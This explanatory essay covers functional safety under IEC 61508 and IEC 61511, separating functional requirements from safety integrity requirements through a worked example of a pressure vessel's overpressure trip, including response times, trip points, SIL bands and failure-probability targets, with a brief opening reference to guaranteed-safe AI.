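# Functional requirements and integrity requirements in safety specifications, and whether guaranteed-safe AI keeps them apart

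## Safety functions and the two-part specification

Functional safety is the part of industrial safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, such as a valve that shuts when pressure climbs too high or a motor that stops when somebody opens a guard. Most of its vocabulary comes from two international standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems across industries. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. Under both, engineers write a safety requirements specification before they design the protective equipment. It contains functional requirements, which state what the equipment must do, when, and how fast, and integrity requirements, which state how likely the equipment must be to do it when needed.

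Some AI researchers now propose systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, called guaranteed-safe AI. These guarantees also pair a description of acceptable behaviour with a bound on probability. It is not obvious whether this pairing matches the engineers' division between functional and integrity requirements, partly because that division is more specific than it looks.

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, published in 2010. Voting on the third closed on 13 November 2026, but Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists it as in development, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The first part of IEC 61511 dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017; IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) consolidates the two texts. VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) bundles all parts of the standard and is not a new edition.

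### A vessel and its trip

In this invented example, a steel vessel stores gas, and its makers rate it for pressures up to 20 bar. A compressor pushes gas in through a feed valve, and an ordinary control system keeps the pressure near 12 bar by adjusting the compressor's speed. If that control system fails while the compressor is running hard, the pressure climbs. A separate trip has its own pressure sensor and logic unit. When the sensor reads 16 bar, the logic unit closes the feed valve so that no more gas gets in.

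IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the definitions part of IEC 61508, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". In the example, the hazard is the gas under pressure, and the hazardous event is the vessel bursting and injuring people nearby. The draft defines the safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a safe state can still carry some risk. The vessel is in its safe state when the feed valve is closed and the pressure is still below 20 bar. This state is easy to maintain because a closed valve stays closed, but according to a note in the draft, some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment.

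A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. Closing the feed valve at 16 bar to prevent bursting from overpressure is one safety function. Protecting against a toxic leak from the same vessel would be another, with its own requirements, even if it closed the same valve.

This definition covers any technology. A spring-loaded relief valve on the vessel would also perform a safety function, even though it has no electronics. IEC 61511 therefore uses a narrower term, safety instrumented function, for what the trip does. A safety instrumented function is a safety function that sensors, a logic unit and final elements carry out together, and that has a specified safety integrity level, one of four bands of required integrity. The final element is the part that physically acts on the process, here the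 feed valve.

The trip is idle nearly all the time. It has to act only on a demand, which in the example is a failure of ordinary control that raises the pressure to 16 bar, the trip point. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), which reprints the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 unaltered, classifies such functions as "demand mode". If the trip breaks, the vessel won't burst unless the process or its control system also fails. In continuous mode, the failure of the safety function is enough on its own to cause the hazard unless somebody intervenes.

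### Random and systematic failures

Both standards define failure as the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function, so identifying a failure requires knowing what the unit was supposed to do. A dangerous failure can leave the safety function unable to act. For example, the feed valve might rust open without anyone noticing until the next test or demand. A safe failure does not have that potential. If the sensor reads high for no reason and the trip closes the valve, the plant loses production but the vessel is in no danger.

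Failures also differ in their cause, and this distinction matters more for the specification. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation, such as corrosion or wear. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but across many valves such failures occur, in the words of IEC's 1997 draft, "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (ie random) times". An engineer with enough records can therefore estimate the failure rate.

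A systematic failure follows from an error in specification, design, installation or maintenance, and it recurs whenever its conditions recur. If an engineer types 26 instead of 16 when setting the trip point, the trip will let the vessel exceed its rating on every demand. Replacing the logic unit but keeping the same setting changes nothing, because only a modification of the design, the procedures or the documents removes the cause. Engineers can also reproduce the failure at will by simulating its cause. The ILO Encyclopaedia, from the International Labour Organization, adds subtler cases, in which a system fails only under one particular combination of inputs, or because an operator entered incomplete data, or in an environmental condition that its designers had not allowed for. None of these failures has a rate in the way that corrosion does. The 1997 draft says that the events leading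 to them "cannot easily be predicted", and that engineers therefore cannot quantify them accurately by statistics. The draft's first example of a cause is human error in the safety requirements specification.

### Where the specification falls in the order of work

The 2003 text of IEC 61511 lays out a sequence of phases from first concept to decommissioning, and the third phase produces the safety requirements specification.

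In the first phase, the hazard and risk assessment, the team describes each hazardous event, the sequence that leads to it, its likelihood and its consequences, and works out how much risk reduction the plant needs. It also has to record its assumptions, including how often it expects demands. In the vessel's sequence, control fails, the compressor keeps raising the pressure past 20 bar, and the shell ruptures. At this point the team should ask whether it needs a trip at all. A compressor that could not physically exceed 20 bar would remove this hazard, and *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide to the standard, treats such inherently safe design as "of primary importance" and protective functions as one method among others.

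If the hazard remains, the second phase allocates safety functions to protection layers. A protection layer is any independent mechanism that reduces risk, such as the control system, the relief valve or an evacuation plan. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the risk reduction claimed for an ordinary control system that does not conform to the standards must be less than tenfold, and in this example the control system's failure starts the hazardous sequence. The trip must provide whatever risk reduction the other layers do not. This phase therefore determines which safety functions are safety instrumented functions and what safety integrity level each one needs.

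Engineers write the safety requirements specification only after the allocation. Its contents must follow from the allocation and be sufficient for the fourth phase, design. After installation, engineers validate the finished system by demonstrating that it meets the specification in all respects. Because design and validation both rely on the same document, a mistake in it can pass through both.

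The team also has to revisit earlier steps in the sequence. Suppose the control system and the trip use the same make of pressure sensor, and a cold night freezes both. The control system then creates a demand just when the trip cannot detect it. Nobody could have spotted this during the hazard study, because the trip had not been designed yet. Under the standard, the team must therefore reconsider both the function and its required integrity once the design exists. During operation, plant staff must also compare the actual rate of demands with the rate assumed when the integrity requirement was set.

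IEC 61508 follows the same order. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), a version of the second edition that marks the changes from the first, contains an overview diagram from each edition. Only the second edition's diagram has a box for writing the specification, separate from allocation and from building the hardware and software.

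### The formal division

In IEC's 1997 draft of IEC 61508, the definitions part describes the safety requirements specification as containing all the requirements of the safety functions that the safety-related systems have to perform. A note divides this specification in two. The "safety functions requirements specification" contains the precise details of the functions. It may be text, a flow diagram, a matrix or a logic diagram, provided it conveys the functions clearly. The "safety integrity requirements specification" contains the integrity requirements of those same functions.

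For the vessel, the safety functions part would require the trip to close the feed valve within a stated time of the pressure reaching 16 bar. The safety integrity part would set a limit on the chance, averaged over time, that the trip fails to do so on demand.

IEC 61511 keeps the distinction between functional and integrity requirements but does not require a separate document for each. Its 2003 edition defines the integrity part as a document and has no matching definition for the functional part. However, it puts everything the specification must contain in a single list, with the safety integrity level between the response time and the trip points.

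What the second part is about depends on the definition of safety integrity. The 1997 draft defines it as a probability: the chance that a safety-related system will carry out its required functions satisfactorily, in all the conditions stated and over a given period. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a University of Glasgow teaching slide, quotes the clause in identical words. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 changes "probability" to "average probability" and otherwise says nearly the same thing about safety instrumented systems. In symbols, safety integrity is

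$$P(\text{the system performs } F \mid C, T)$$

where $F$ is the required function, $C$ the stated conditions and $T$ the stated period. The probability has no value until somebody has filled in all three. $F$ comes from the functional part of the specification, so the integrity part cannot stand alone: "99 per cent" means nothing until one knows 99 per cent of what. The conditions matter as well. A figure that holds for a feed valve in a heated building may not hold for the same valve outdoors in January.

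This definition calls safety integrity a probability, and a note to it says that all causes of failure leading to an unsafe state should count, including systematic ones. The same note adds that integrity depends on many factors that engineers can only consider qualitatively. To handle this, the draft splits integrity into two components. Hardware safety integrity concerns random hardware failures, which engineers can usually quantify. Systematic safety integrity concerns systematic failures, which are usually not quantifiable. In most real cases, part of the defined probability therefore has no measured value. A calculated figure for the vessel's trip, for example, would normally cover the rusting valve but not the mistyped 26.

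### Why the standards keep the two apart

The simplest reason is that the same function may need different levels of integrity in different places. If the vessel stands in a fenced compound that people visit twice a year, and an identical one stands behind the wall of a staff canteen, both have the same functional requirement: close the feed valve at 16 bar. But risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both are higher at the canteen, so the trip there has to be more dependable. Its designers might fit two pressure sensors and let either one close the valve. This is why the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 explicitly does not specify the required integrity level for any safety function, and instead offers a framework and example methods for working it out.

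The function can also change without changing the required integrity. If tests show that the feed valve closes more slowly than its designers thought, they may lower the trip point from 16 bar to 15. The required integrity, which came from the consequences of a burst and the frequency of demands, may well stay the same.

The other reason is that one piece of equipment can serve several functions. Logic units are expensive and can handle many inputs, so the one that trips the vessel might also stop a transfer pump when its seal leaks, which would at worst cause a minor injury. The vessel trip needs a high integrity level and the pump trip a low one. The specification can record both levels because integrity is assigned to each function rather than to the equipment, and the standard needs only a rule for the parts they share. In the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, shared hardware and software must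 meet the highest level among the functions that use them, unless the designers can show that the lower-level functions cannot impair the higher-level ones. The pump's leak sensor can stay at the lower level because only the pump trip uses it.

Sharing equipment with the ordinary control system requires more care. In the example, the control system acts on the compressor, and only the trip uses the feed valve. If the control system also used the feed valve, a valve stuck open could both create the demand for the trip and prevent the trip from working. The standard allows this sharing only after an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

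IEC 61508 was not consistent about this at first. Its first edition set numerical failure targets for safety-related systems. The second edition reworded the targets to apply to the safety functions that those systems carry out.

Safety depends on the functional part of the specification as well as on reliability. Omron's *Is IEC 61508 Only Concerned About Ensuring Safety By Improving Reliability?* reprints the IEC's answer to the question in its title, which is no, because the standard also depends on "the effective and correct specification of the safety functions themselves". Better sensors and a second feed valve would make the trip set at 26 bar more likely to work at that pressure, but the pressure would already have exceeded the vessel's 20 bar rating.

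## What the functional requirements state

Clause 10.3 of IEC 61511-1 lists what a safety requirements specification must contain. In the 2003 edition, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the list has 27 entries and doesn't label any of them as functional or integrity requirements. More than half describe what the function does. For the vessel, these entries add enough detail to "close the feed valve at 16 bar" that a contractor can build the function and an inspector can reject it if it doesn't comply.

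The 2016 edition has 29 entries, two of them new. One is a list of the input and output devices that belong to each function, and the other covers how to carry out proof tests, which are periodic tests for hidden failures. The committee also reworded several older entries, although the edition's foreword does not list this clause among the main technical changes. Ed Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee and runs the consultancy Kenexis, reads out and comments on each entry in the company's podcast.

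### The safe state

The specification must define the safe state of the process for each safety instrumented function. Under the guidance in Part 2 of the standard, the engineer lists the flows that must stop or start, the valves that must open or close, and the operating state of any pumps and compressors. The engineer also specifies the order of these steps if it matters. The 2016 wording adds that the safe state must be stable and that the function must have avoided or sufficiently mitigated the hazardous event.

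For the vessel, the safe state is a closed feed valve and a pressure below 20 bar. Stopping the compressor is not part of this safety function, because the closed valve protects the vessel whether or not the compressor stops. Stopping it when the valve closes would still be sensible, because otherwise it pumps against a closed valve.

Marszal says on the Kenexis podcast that the listed actions should be "minimum and sufficient" for the one hazard. His example is a fired heater whose fuel line has two shut-off valves and a bleed valve between them. On a trip, the logic closes the shut-off valves and opens the bleed valve. Only closing the shut-off valves prevents an explosion, so only that action belongs to the safety function. The plant can still open the bleed valve, provided the specification doesn't count that as part of the function. According to the part 2 guidance, the practical reason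 is that the wider the boundary of the function, the harder it is to show that its probability of failure on demand meets the target. If the function included stopping the compressor, a jammed motor switch would count as a failure of the trip even if the feed valve closed correctly.

A separate entry covers states that are safe individually but hazardous together. The standard's examples are an overloaded emergency storage tank and several vessels relieving into one flare system at once. Hazard study teams usually follow one scenario from beginning to end, and Marszal warns that they easily miss such combinations unless a checklist prompts them.

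### Trip point and response time

A trip point must be above the highest pressure reached in normal operation and below the pressure that causes harm. According to the guidance, whoever sets it must also allow for the system's response and the accuracy of the measurement, and must discuss both with the designers. The trip point and the response time therefore have to be worked out together.

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Once control fails, the pressure in the vessel rises by 0.2 bar per second. Between the trip point and the vessel's rating, the trip has

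$$t_{\text{available}} = \frac{20 - 16}{0.2} = 20 \text{ seconds}$$

The sensor takes 1 second to register the pressure, the logic unit takes 0.5 seconds to react and the valve takes 6 seconds to close, for a total of 7.5 seconds. If the pressure keeps climbing at the full rate until the valve is shut, it peaks at 17.5 bar. This assumption is cautious because a half-closed valve already slows the flow.

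The specification requires a response within 10 seconds, although the equipment can respond in 7.5 and the process allows 20. The 2.5 seconds above the equipment's response time allow for valves slowing as they wear and dirt builds up. If the requirement were 7.5 seconds, the trip would fail it as soon as a valve stiffened slightly, even though the vessel was still well protected. The 10 seconds between the requirement and the process limit allow for errors in the assumptions about the process, mainly the rate of rise.

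Some engineers follow a rule of thumb that a function should respond in half the time available, and the vessel's requirement happens to match it. Marszal rejects the rule in the Kenexis episode on response times, and holds that the function only has to take less than the time available. By his criterion, 19 seconds would be fast enough for the vessel only if the pressure never rose faster than 0.2 bar per second and the sensor never read low. It seems better to work out how wrong those assumptions might be than to halve the figure by habit.

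The same reasoning gives the limits for the trip point. Suppose the pressure in normal operation never exceeds 13 bar and the sensor is accurate to within 0.2 bar. Then

$$P_{\text{normal}} + e < P_{\text{trip}} < P_{\text{max}} - r\,t_{\text{required}} - e$$

where $P_{\text{normal}}$ is the highest normal pressure, $e$ the sensor error, $P_{\text{max}}$ the vessel's rating, $r$ the rate of rise and $t_{\text{required}}$ the required response time. With these figures the trip point must lie between 13.2 and 17.8 bar. At 17.8 bar there is no slack at all, and a slightly faster rise would take the vessel past its rating. At 13.2 bar, a small disturbance would close the valve for no good reason. At 16 bar, a sensor that reads 0.2 bar low leaves 3.8 bar of room, so a trip that takes its full 10 seconds still works with the pressure rising at 0.38 bar per second, nearly twice the assumed rate.

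The guidance's own examples are inconsistent on this point. Its example of a safety function is preventing a vessel's pressure from exceeding 100 bar, and its example of a safety instrumented function is closing a valve within 5 seconds when the same vessel reaches 100 bar. The pressure could keep rising during those 5 seconds. The examples are presumably meant to show how to word a requirement, but a trip copied from them would start too late.

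The 2016 edition created a different difficulty by tying the response time to the "process safety time", which it defines as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. For the vessel, this is the 40 seconds after control fails at 12 bar. A 35-second trip would appear to comply, but it cannot begin until the pressure reaches 16 bar, 20 seconds after control fails, so the valve would finish closing with the pressure at 23 bar.

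Marszal gives the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, the temperature rises through its normal range, and the heat then takes time to pass through the metal pocket around the thermometer. All of this counts as process safety time, but the safety function can't use any of it. A note to the definition requires the function to detect the failure and finish acting soon enough, so a careful reader would not be misled. Still, Marszal said in January 2025 that the committee planned to put "maximum equipment response time" in this entry in the next edition. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, already separates the two times and counts the available time from the trip point to the failure event or design condition.

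Someone still has to divide the 10 seconds among the devices, because a valve supplier can't use a total for the whole function. Marszal usually allots 1 second to the sensor, 1 to the logic unit and 8 to the valve. The valve gets the most because valves move at roughly an inch per second, so a six-inch valve takes about six seconds. The vessel's equipment fits this split. A 30-inch valve would not, because with the usual second each for the sensor and logic unit, the function would need about 32 seconds, far more than the time available for the vessel. For an overspeeding compressor, even 10 seconds is too long, because the function has to act within a second or two.

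### What counts as a closed valve

The entry on output actions also requires criteria for success. According to the guidance, "Shut off the flow" is usually not enough, because the designer needs to know how completely and how fast the flow must stop. Cutting the flow below 10 per cent within a minute may be enough for one heating duty, while another process needs tight shut-off in a few seconds.

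The 2003 text gives "tight shut-off valves" as its example of such a criterion, and the 2016 text replaces this with the leakage rate. Kenexis' *Determining and Documenting Leak Tightness Requirements* criticizes the older phrase because one industry guide lets it mean either of two leakage classes, and because cautious engineers tend to order expensive tight valves where a small leak would be harmless.

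How much the closed valve may leak depends on how long the vessel has to stay safe. In this example, the pressure could be 18 bar by the time the valve closes, if the trip takes its full 10 seconds. An open valve raises the pressure by 0.2 bar per second, so a closed valve that leaks 1 per cent of the full flow raises it by 0.002 bar per second, and the vessel reaches 20 bar about 17 minutes after the valve closes. If it could be eight hours before anyone stops the compressor, the leak has to stay below roughly 0.035 per cent of full flow. A valve that is good enough at a plant with an operator on site could therefore be inadequate at an unstaffed one.

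### Logic, manual shutdown and reset

The logic entry covers the relationship between inputs and outputs, including any calculations and any conditions that must hold before an action can start. Engineers often record it in a cause-and-effect diagram, a grid with a row for each measurement, a column for each action and a mark wherever a measurement triggers an action. The vessel's diagram needs one row and one column. On a large plant, nearly every measurement can trigger nearly every action, and Marszal points out that the diagram alone then does not show which actions make up a given safety function. The specification therefore also needs a list of functions.

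Unless the specification states otherwise, the standard also requires a manual control, such as an emergency push button, that operates the final elements independently of the logic unit. The specification gives the button's location. For the vessel, a button by the compound gate might release the air holding the valve open, so that it works even if the logic unit has frozen.

After a trip, the system must keep the process in its safe state until somebody resets it, again unless the specification requires otherwise. Suppose the vessel's valve closes at 16 bar and users draw off gas until the pressure falls to 12. If the valve then reopened by itself while the control system was still broken, the pressure would climb again and cause repeated demands. Marszal recommends in another Kenexis episode that operators reset valves one at a time rather than a dozen together. He allows for automatic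 reset where leaving a valve in its safe position for too long would create a new hazard.

Restarting has its own entry. The Kenexis podcast describes a trip that stops a pump when the flow through it is too low. A stopped pump has no flow, so a simple version of this trip would prevent anyone from starting the pump again. The usual solution is to suspend the trip for a set time after someone presses the start button and rearm it once the flow has recovered. If the flow doesn't recover within that time, the pump stops. This is a functional requirement that a designer who thinks only about normal running would miss.

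### Plant modes and detected faults

A function that is right for normal operation can be wrong in other modes. Marszal's example is a heater that cracks heavy oil in several parallel tubes. Carbon builds up in the tubes, and operators clean one at a time while the others keep working. No oil flows through a tube during cleaning, and in any other mode that would be a reason to shut the heater down, so the logic needs a cleaning mode. For the vessel, the most likely special mode is calibration. A technician who applies 16 bar to check the sensor will close the feed valve, so the specification has to state whether that is acceptable or whether the technician may bypass the trip, and what ends the bypass.

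The clause has two overlapping entries on modes. Marszal can't see why both are there, and he said he would raise this with the committee.

The specification must also state what happens when the system detects a fault in itself, and the options depend on what equipment remains. The vessel has a single pressure sensor and its trip works in demand mode, so under the 2003 text the plant has two choices if diagnostics find that the sensor has failed. It can take a specified action to reach the safe state, which here means closing the valve, or it can keep running during the repair if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the working trip did. An operator watching a separate gauge would have to be ready day and night to press the button within 20 seconds, so closing the valve looks like the better choice.

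If the plant had two sensors and either could trip the valve, it could keep running on the good one during the repair. In continuous mode, when a function depends entirely on the faulty part, the plant does not have this option and must take the specified action. Detecting the fault and acting on it must together take less time than the hazardous event takes to develop.

The action need not be a full shutdown. In the last Kenexis episode on the clause, Marszal describes a refinery unit that burns hydrogen sulphide in air enriched with pure oxygen. Too much oxygen can set fire to the catalyst, and a high-temperature trip guards against this. If the temperature sensor fails, stopping the unit might stop the whole refinery, but carrying on as before would be reckless. He suggests shutting off only the added oxygen and running on plain air until someone repairs the sensor.

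### Testing the entries

The standard calls for requirements that are clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible. A functional requirement is verifiable if there is a test the trip could fail. The vessel's requirements and tests might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

| Entry | The vessel's requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Valve closed and pressure below 20 bar for eight hours | Trip the valve with the compressor running and record the pressure |
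| Trip point | Trip at 16 bar, accurate to 0.2 bar | Apply a slowly rising reference pressure to the sensor and note where the logic unit trips |
| Response time | Valve shut within 10 seconds | Step the reference pressure past 16 bar and time the valve |
| Success criterion | Leakage below 0.035 per cent of full flow | Measure the flow past the closed valve |
| Logic | High pressure closes the valve | Simulate every input in the cause-and-effect diagram |
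| Manual shutdown | Button works without the logic unit | Force the logic unit's output to "open" and press the button |
| Reset | Valve stays shut until an operator resets it | After a trip, return the sensor to 12 bar and wait |
| Plant modes | Calibration bypass ends after one hour | Start a bypass, let the hour pass and apply 16 bar |
| Detected fault | Loss of the sensor signal closes the valve | Disconnect the sensor |

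Engineers need to repeat some of these tests throughout the life of the plant. The Kenexis article on leakage, for instance, requires them to measure how much gets past the valve both during validation and in the periodic tests.

### Sorting the list

We can sort the entries in the standard's list into functional and integrity requirements by asking whether changing each one would alter what the trip does, how likely the trip is to do it, or both. The standard doesn't make this division itself. The 27 entries in the 2003 list divide as follows.

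| Kind | Entries |
|---|---|
| Functional (15) | Description of the functions; safe state; safe states that are hazardous together; response time; measurements and trip points; output actions and success criteria; logic; manual shutdown; reset; start-up and restart; interfaces with other systems and operators; plant modes and the functions each one needs; normal and abnormal modes; action on a detected fault; dangerous combinations of outputs |
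| Integrity (1) | Safety integrity level and mode of operation |
| Both (11) | Common-cause failure; demand sources and rate; proof-test interval; energise or de-energise to trip; maximum spurious trip rate; failure modes and desired response; application software; bypasses; repair time; environmental extremes; survival in a major accident |

The 2016 edition added two entries. The device list is functional, and the entry on carrying out proof tests serves both purposes. Some placements are debatable. The spurious trip rate, for example, limits how often the trip acts when it isn't needed, which is a kind of reliability but not safety integrity. Moving an entry or two would not change the general picture, in which only one entry is purely about integrity and a large group cannot be split into functional and integrity parts.

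Repair time, for example, affects both integrity and function. It is used to calculate the trip's probability of failure, and the fault rules in the standard also use it as a deadline. If a plant is running on its one good sensor and the repair takes longer than the calculation assumed, the system or its operators must take the specified action, in this case closing the valve.

Similarly, the proof-test interval affects the failure probability and can also change what engineers have to build. Marszal gives the hypothetical example of a valve that needs a full test every year at a plant that shuts down only every five years. The plant needs a bypass line around the valve so that the valve can close during the test without stopping production, and it needs a way to make sure that nobody leaves the bypass open. Engineers need to identify these requirements well before start-up.

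The assumed demand rate helps set the required integrity level, and the assumed sources of demand determine what the function must handle. The vessel's pressure rise of 0.2 bar per second comes from one such source, a control failure while the compressor is running hard. Common-cause failure matters to integrity because one event can disable two devices at once, and the remedy is often a physical feature. For example, if dirty gas tends to block the pipes to the sensors, the specification may require a supply of clean gas to flush them.

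A requirement to survive a fire is usually stated as a time, such as how long a valve must remain operable in the flames. This specifies what the valve must do and is also one of the conditions under which its required probability of working must hold. That probability must also hold at the specified extremes of temperature, humidity and vibration, which the supplier must build for.

The choice between energising and de-energising to trip affects both parts most directly. Compressed air holds the vessel's feed valve open against a spring. If the air supply fails, the spring closes the valve, so a cut hose is a nuisance rather than a dangerous failure. Marszal describes a refinery reactor where designers usually make the opposite choice for the emergency vent valve. The valve needs air pressure to open, because venting the reactor needlessly can damage it and send a great deal of flammable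 material to the flare. A loss of air then leaves the plant unprotected. For equipment that does not go to its safe state on loss of power, the standard therefore requires a backup supply and ways of detecting a lost supply or a broken circuit.

### Does everything on the list belong there?

Marszal thinks much of the list does not belong in a specification. In his view, a specification describes attributes of equipment or software for the people who will buy, configure and install it. A supplier has no use for the assumed demand rate, which belongs in the hazard study. Test intervals and repair times belong with the reliability calculations, and test methods belong in maintenance procedures, where technicians will look for them. He would even leave out the safety integrity level and refer readers to the report that explains its selection.

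Marszal also objects to the duplication that results when companies turn the clause into a form with 29 questions and fill it in once for every function, as some do. A shut-off valve on a fired heater may serve five to ten functions, so its details appear five to ten times. Somebody changes one copy and forgets the others, and Marszal says the documents are usually inconsistent before the plant starts up. He also objects that the 2016 text assigns many device properties to the function, such as a sensor's trip point and accuracy, although several functions may rely on the same sensor. He would replace the form with general requirements that apply everywhere, a data sheet for each function and device, and a cause-and-effect diagram for the logic.

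Marszal has a commercial interest in this argument, because Kenexis sells software that stores each item once and prints it wherever a reader needs it. But his argument about copies seems right, and it doesn't depend on the software. His proposal is also milder than it sounds, because engineers would still record demand rates and test intervals in one document, and the specification would refer to it. His own company's printed data sheets also show the integrity level.

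The standard already permits most of this. Under the part 2 guidance, the specification may be one document or several, including drawings and procedures. The clause requires the collection to be complete, because staff can later check the assumed demand and failure rates against experience only if they can find them. The guidance also calls for the proof-test interval to be settled at the start, because a trip that staff test every three years may need more redundancy than one they test annually. Marszal's own example of the bypass line supports the same conclusion, since an interval that forces somebody to buy pipework is a requirement on the equipment, whichever document records it.

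The entries also depend on each other, which can be hard to see when they are on separate data sheets. Suppose the vessel's owner installs a more powerful compressor, and the pressure now rises by 0.4 bar per second after a control failure. The time between 16 and 20 bar drops from 20 seconds to 10. Each device still meets the response time on its data sheet, which is 1 second for the sensor, 1 for the logic unit and 8 for the valve, but together they now take all 10 seconds available. An engineer would notice only if the specification connected the valve's 8 seconds to the compressor, which means recording the assumed source of demand alongside the response time, or at least linking the two.

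## What the integrity requirements state

Only one entry in the standard's list is about integrity alone. It requires the safety integrity level (SIL) and mode of operation of each function. For the vessel's trip, an engineer might write "SIL 2, demand mode, PFDavg no higher than 0.005" (the figures are again illustrative). PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance, averaged over time, that a rarely used safety function fails when it is needed. Engineers work backwards to this entry from how often they could accept the vessel rupturing.

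### From tolerable risk to a target

Someone first has to decide what frequency of rupture is tolerable, as the standard does not give a number. The 2003 text, as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A note adds a principle common to many countries, under which owners keep adding protection until its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose the vessel's owner sets the tolerable frequency at one rupture in 100,000 years.

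The next step is to estimate how often the vessel would burst without the trip. About once in five years, the control system fails in a way that drives the pressure up, which makes 0.2 demands a year. The vessel also has a spring-loaded relief valve that should open before the pressure reaches 20 bar, and it fails once in 100 demands. Without a trip, the frequency of rupture would be

$$0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002 \text{ per year}$$

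or once in 500 years. This is 200 times too often, so the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 200:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \le \frac{0.00001}{0.002} = 0.005$$

This calculation is a small example of layer of protection analysis, one of several methods that Part 3 of IEC 61511 covers. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating cause by the failure probability of each independent protection layer and compares the result with the tolerable frequency. The remaining gap becomes the target for the safety instrumented function, and the analyst calculates it without using any data about the trip's own hardware.

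The target depends heavily on what else is on the site. If the vessel had no relief valve, the trip could be allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 20,000. If the vessel stood in a remote compound where the owner could tolerate one rupture in 10,000 years, one failure in 20 demands would be acceptable.

An owner can therefore make the trip's job look easier by claiming more for the other equipment, but such claims are limited. Under the 2003 text, nobody may assume that an ordinary control system creates demands less often than $10^{-5}$ per hour, or about once in 11 years. The vessel's figure of once in five years is acceptable, but a claim of once in a century would require a control system that conforms to the standard. Claims for operators are limited too. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an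 operator fails to take the correct action on demand, and 0.01 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Even 0.1 would be too optimistic at the vessel, because the pressure climbs from 16 to 20 bar in 20 seconds.

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. The relief valve and the trip are allowed to fail together on at most one demand in 20,000. Suppose dirty gas clogs both the relief valve and the sensor's pipe, disabling both layers, on one demand in 2,000. The vessel then bursts about once in 10,000 years, ten times too often, even if the trip never fails for any other reason. The 2003 text gives plugged relief valves combined with plugged sensors as an example of what designers should look for. Part 3 also warns that its methods can understate the risk if analysts neglect common causes or the independence of the layers.

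### Four levels and two modes

The standards divide the targets into four bands, each ten times as demanding as the one below it.

| Level | Demand mode: PFDavg | Demand mode: risk reduction | Continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to below $10^{-4}$ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to below $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to below $10^{-3}$ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to below $10^{-7}$ |
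| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to below $10^{-2}$ | over 100, up to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to below $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to below $10^{-1}$ | over 10, up to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to below $10^{-5}$ |

The vessel's target of 0.005 is in the SIL 2 band. In *Concepts and Requirements*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand describe SIL 3 as the highest level for low-demand systems in the process industry and give railway signalling as a common use of SIL 4. Under the 2003 text, process engineers should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can and consider a safer process or more protection layers instead. Without its relief valve, the vessel would need a SIL 4 trip.

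The usual dividing line between the two sets of figures is one demand a year. HSE uses this line, and the 2003 text recommends the hourly figures for functions with more frequent demands. This is because multiplying the demand rate by PFDavg works only if demands are rare enough that a test usually finds a hidden failure before a demand does. Suppose the trip faced ten demands a year and had one test a year. If the valve stuck, the next demand would typically arrive about five weeks later, so nearly every dangerous failure would end in a hazardous event. The multiplication would give five hazardous events for each valve failure, which is impossible if staff repair the valve after the first. For such functions it makes more sense to limit the frequency of dangerous failures directly.

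The two scales agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFDavg of 0.01 lets through one event in 100 years. Taking a year as roughly 10,000 hours, as Lundteigen and Rausand do, that is $10^{-6}$ per hour. On their respective scales, 0.01 and $10^{-6}$ both mark the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The choice of mode can change whether the same equipment meets its required level. Suppose the vessel had no ordinary control system, and the safety system itself held the pressure at 12 bar all year. Any dangerous failure would then let the pressure rise until the relief valve had to open. Keeping ruptures to one in 100,000 years would require such failures to occur no more than once in 1,000 years, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is again SIL 2. But a sensor, logic unit and valve with a combined dangerous failure rate of $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$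 per hour would only reach SIL 1, however often technicians tested them, because each failure would take effect before the next test. The 2003 text therefore forbids engineers who use the hourly table from considering the test interval or the demand rate when they determine the level.

A level is also a coarser requirement than a number. Some teams choose a level without calculating any frequencies, for example by using a risk graph. They pick categories for the severity of the harm, how often people are present, whether they could get away and how often demands occur, then read off the level. The 2003 text allows the target to be a specific value after a quantitative analysis, or the whole band after a qualitative one. A trip that fails on one demand in 110 and a trip that fails on one in 900 both satisfy SIL 2. With the first, the vessel would rupture about once every 55,000 years, nearly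 twice as often as the owner accepts.

### What a design achieves

The standard requires a calculation showing that the design meets its target. The vessel's trip has one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. Dangerous failures that the system's diagnostics miss occur at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour in the sensor and $10^{-6}$ per hour in the valve, or about one valve failure every 114 years. The logic unit checks itself continuously, and its supplier quotes a failure probability of 0.0001.

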